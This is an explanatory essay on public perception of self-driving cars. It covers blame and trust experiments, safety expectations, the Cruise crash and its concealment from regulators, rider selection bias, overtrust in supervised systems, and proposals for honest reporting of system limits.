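In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024), a Cardiff University team compared how people judged automated cars and human drivers in six crashes. In five, participants blamed the automated car more and trusted it less than a human driver who had done the same thing with the same result. In the sixth, they blamed the human much more. A follow-up experiment traced this exception to participants' belief that a human was more likely to have seen that danger coming. So people judge each driver by what they believe it should be able to do, rather than simply holding machines to a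 higher standard.

Failures caused by missing data can look absurd to people, who know that deep water is dangerous without any training on flooded roads. In two studies reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, participants blamed both human drivers and automated cars less when the situation was hard. But they blamed the automated car more than the human, even in situations that were harder for the car. Telling the public that a scene was rare in the training data may therefore do little to reduce blame.

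In an experiment outside driving, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets on a screen. Participants lost more trust in the aid when it missed targets they found easy than when it missed difficult ones. By the same logic, a robotaxi that hits a clearly visible barrier should lose more trust than one that fails to avoid a child running out from behind a van, although the second crash may do more harm.

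Even trial judges, despite their professional training, can judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 933 trial judges read about injuries caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver. They assigned more liability to the self-driving car and treated the same injuries as more serious when it caused them. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found a similar bias in moral judgements. Participants were more willing to justify an action in a crash dilemma when a human took it than when a self-driving car did.

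All these participants read about invented crashes and answered immediately. The experiments are good evidence that who or what is driving affects people's reactions, but they can't show how long those reactions last or whether they stop anyone from riding.

### Who gets the blame in a supervised car

When a human and a machine share the driving, the results are less consistent. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes an experiment in which 786 Americans read about cars with two drivers, one to drive and one to step in after a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how much each driver was to blame for a pedestrian's death. The published version of this research, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), reports that when only one driver made a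 mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people held human drivers responsible even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* reports the opposite tendency in another study of semi-automated cars. The scenarios differed, so the split of blame probably depends on details such as whether the person or the automated system made the more obvious mistake.

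The company gets most of the blame for a crash when there is no human driver to share it. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. A gap in training data can therefore damage a robotaxi company's reputation, while the same gap in a Level 2 car can go almost unnoticed because the public may blame only a careless driver.

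### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

People may think less of Waymo after reading about the crash of Uber's test car in Tempe. The best experimental evidence for this kind of effect comes from studies of government software. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. Participants learned that either an algorithm or an official had made a mistake, then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake because they thought algorithms were more like one another than people are.

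When one self-driving car fails, people can correctly infer that others in its fleet have the same flaw, because they share software. The inference is less reliable across companies, which use different sensors, training data and rules. Still, a gap in one company's data is some reason to ask whether its competitors have the same one, especially if they all collect data in the same sunny cities. A careless company can also reduce public trust in its careful competitors, which gives them a reason to support reporting rules that apply to everyone.

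### How much safer than humans

People want self-driving cars to be clearly better than human drivers before they accept them. Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* describes a study that put the requirement at four to five times as safe. As a cut in the death rate, this is:

1 − 1/4 = 75%

1 − 1/5 = 80%

Other methods give higher figures, and *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* cites evidence that people want the cars to be orders of magnitude safer. The multiple depends heavily on how researchers ask, but in all of this work people want the cars to be safer than human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews further experiments with the same result.

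*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) examined why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, using three studies with 4,566 participants. The reasons included a general aversion to letting algorithms decide and most people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash a third as often as the average driver would need a car three times as safe as that driver just to match how safe they think they are. That belief is sometimes true, since the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

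People's overconfidence in their own driving explains only a little of the distrust of driverless cars in YouGov's May survey. When asked which was safer to ride in, 72% chose a car they drove themselves and 8% chose a driverless car. When the alternative was a car driven by an average person, 65% chose that car and 7% chose the driverless one.

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Most people seem to think its record is much worse than that. Many have probably never seen the figures, or don't believe a company's account of itself.

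### What happened to Cruise

A crash involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how a failure on the road can damage trust between a company and its regulators. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified this second impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

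A person under a car is a very rare scene, and better training data might have helped the software recognise it. But pulling over was a design choice. Moving out of traffic is dangerous when the software has lost track of a pedestrian, even though it is sensible after a minor bump.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Senior employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it, and they relied on a video to show it instead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out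 the dragging.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

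The DMV suspended Cruise because it found the cars unsafe for public use and found that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. We can't know what would have happened if Cruise had been honest at the October 3 meeting, but the order of events suggests that the misrepresentation did more damage than the software fault, which Cruise repaired within weeks. Waymo has since had several public failures, including the school bus violations and the San Francisco blackout, and California has restricted its service without shutting it down. If Cruise had been honest, it would probably have faced a recall and a pause.

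That comparison has weaknesses. Dragging a trapped woman is worse than anything in Waymo's record so far. Cruise also had less goodwill to lose, because the DMV had already made it halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023 after a collision with a fire engine. General Motors closed Cruise 14 months after the crash, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The concealment can explain the lost permit much better than the closure.

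### Distrust that has nothing to do with driving

Many objections to driverless cars would remain even if the cars drove better. In a University of California San Diego analysis of survey answers from 4,631 US adults, about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor (KPBS, *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*, 2026). The study appeared in March 2026, but the survey took place in late 2021, before most Americans could have seen a robotaxi (HealthDay, 2026).

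Newer survey answers are similar. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and the same share named technical malfunctions. Difficulty with unexpected situations, the concern closest to gaps in training data, came next at 53%.

CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* reports a US survey in which 53% of respondents said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi. Even with an assurance that the taxis were 100% safe, 42% still refused. The assurance changed surprisingly few answers, though some of those who refused may not have believed it.

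Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Those who had ridden in an automated car were about as likely to want this as those who hadn't. Collecting more data wouldn't give robotaxi passengers that control, and a passenger who grabs the wheel in an emergency may make things worse.

### Riders chose to ride

Companies often argue that people distrust self-driving cars less once they have ridden in one. In Cox's survey, 83% of riders said their opinion of autonomous vehicles had improved afterwards, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

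But people who already like self-driving cars are more likely to book a ride, and a hypothetical example shows how much this can explain. Suppose 20% of adults are enthusiasts, and that 80% of enthusiasts but only 10% of other adults are comfortable with the cars. Suppose also that 28% of the enthusiasts and 1% of the others take a ride, and that the ride changes nobody's mind.

| | Share of all adults | Comfortable |
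|---|---|---|
| Riders | 6.4% | 71% |
| Non-riders | 93.6% | 21% |

These figures almost exactly match the real survey, although the ride had no effect in this example. Riding probably does reassure some people, because so many riders report a change in their own opinion. To measure the effect, researchers would have to offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone later. Even that study would leave out people who would refuse a free ride.

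### Too much trust

More trust can be dangerous in a Level 2 car, which needs an attentive driver. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive without supervision. Nearly one in ten drivers believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. Telematics Wire reports that millennials were less afraid of self-driving vehicles than baby boomers in 2024 (60% compared with 77%), but more likely to believe wrongly that such a car was on sale. A campaign that only reduced fear could put people who believe this in more danger.

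Experience can strengthen a driver's misplaced trust in a self-driving system. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, for example, was supervising it on a route that the test fleet had driven many times. If a system needs help once every 1,000 miles, someone who drives 30 miles a day will see about a month of good driving between failures. If engineers fill half of the remaining gaps in the training data, that period grows to about two months, and the driver gets even less practice at noticing trouble. The remaining failures are also more likely to involve unusual scenes, which take a driver longer to understand.

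The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving in 2026. In a Dutch survey of 1,038 drivers, 86% feared that people would become less alert as cars took over more of the driving, according to IO+'s *61 percent are not yet ready to use a self-driving car* (2026).

### Reporting gaps honestly

A public report on a car's limits should let an outsider check what the company claims. These examples use invented numbers.

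| Subject | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | "Our cars handle most weather" | "We stop accepting trips when rain exceeds 10 mm an hour. This happened on 12 days last year" |
| Known failures | "Such incidents are extremely rare" | "Our cars illegally passed 4 of the 20,000 stopped school buses they met" |
| Repairs | "We have resolved the issue" | "We have had no failures in 6,000 encounters since the update. We need 15,000 to be confident that the rate has fallen" |
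| Unknown scenes | "Our system is always learning" | "Our cars still meet a new kind of rare scene about every 27,000 miles" |

The company should also explain how it counted, give regulators the full recording of a serious crash, and describe in words the worst thing the recording shows. If an earlier statement turns out to be wrong, the company should correct it publicly. If missing data might be the cause, the company should name the other causes it has checked, because saying "we are adding more training data" can hide a bad rule or a staff mistake.

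Many people want companies to disclose safety information. In a campaign group's poll of three Texas cities, 80% to 83% of respondents supported requiring companies to report all collisions to the government, according to FOX 4's *Poll*. Another campaign group's survey of 2,023 US adults found that 74% wanted manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their cars can drive safely, as Yanni India News' *Ford BlueCruise Linked To 3 Deaths* (2026) reports. Both groups favour stricter rules, and support for disclosure does not necessarily mean that people trust the companies providing the information.

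Some experimental evidence suggests that warning people about a system's limits protects their trust in it. Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They gave 51 people different descriptions of the system and had them drive in a simulator three times over six weeks. People who had read an idealised description kept losing trust as they ran into problems the description had left out. Problems that people knew about beforehand did not reduce their trust. The study was small and tested a simple system that users could supervise, so it is only indirect evidence about how far people living around robotaxis would trust them.

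Knowing more about the technology doesn't guarantee confidence in it. The market research company J.D. Power (2026) found that 58% of US consumers could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024, but that their confidence had not risen as much. A frank report may even lower trust at first, particularly among people who had expected too much from a supervised car and would be better off trusting it less.

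Reporting failures honestly can also put a company at a disadvantage. Suppose one company publishes all 40 of its failures and a competitor with the same record publishes only five. Readers comparing the two will prefer the competitor. Regulators can remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to report the same events in the same form and to state how many miles or encounters the reports cover.
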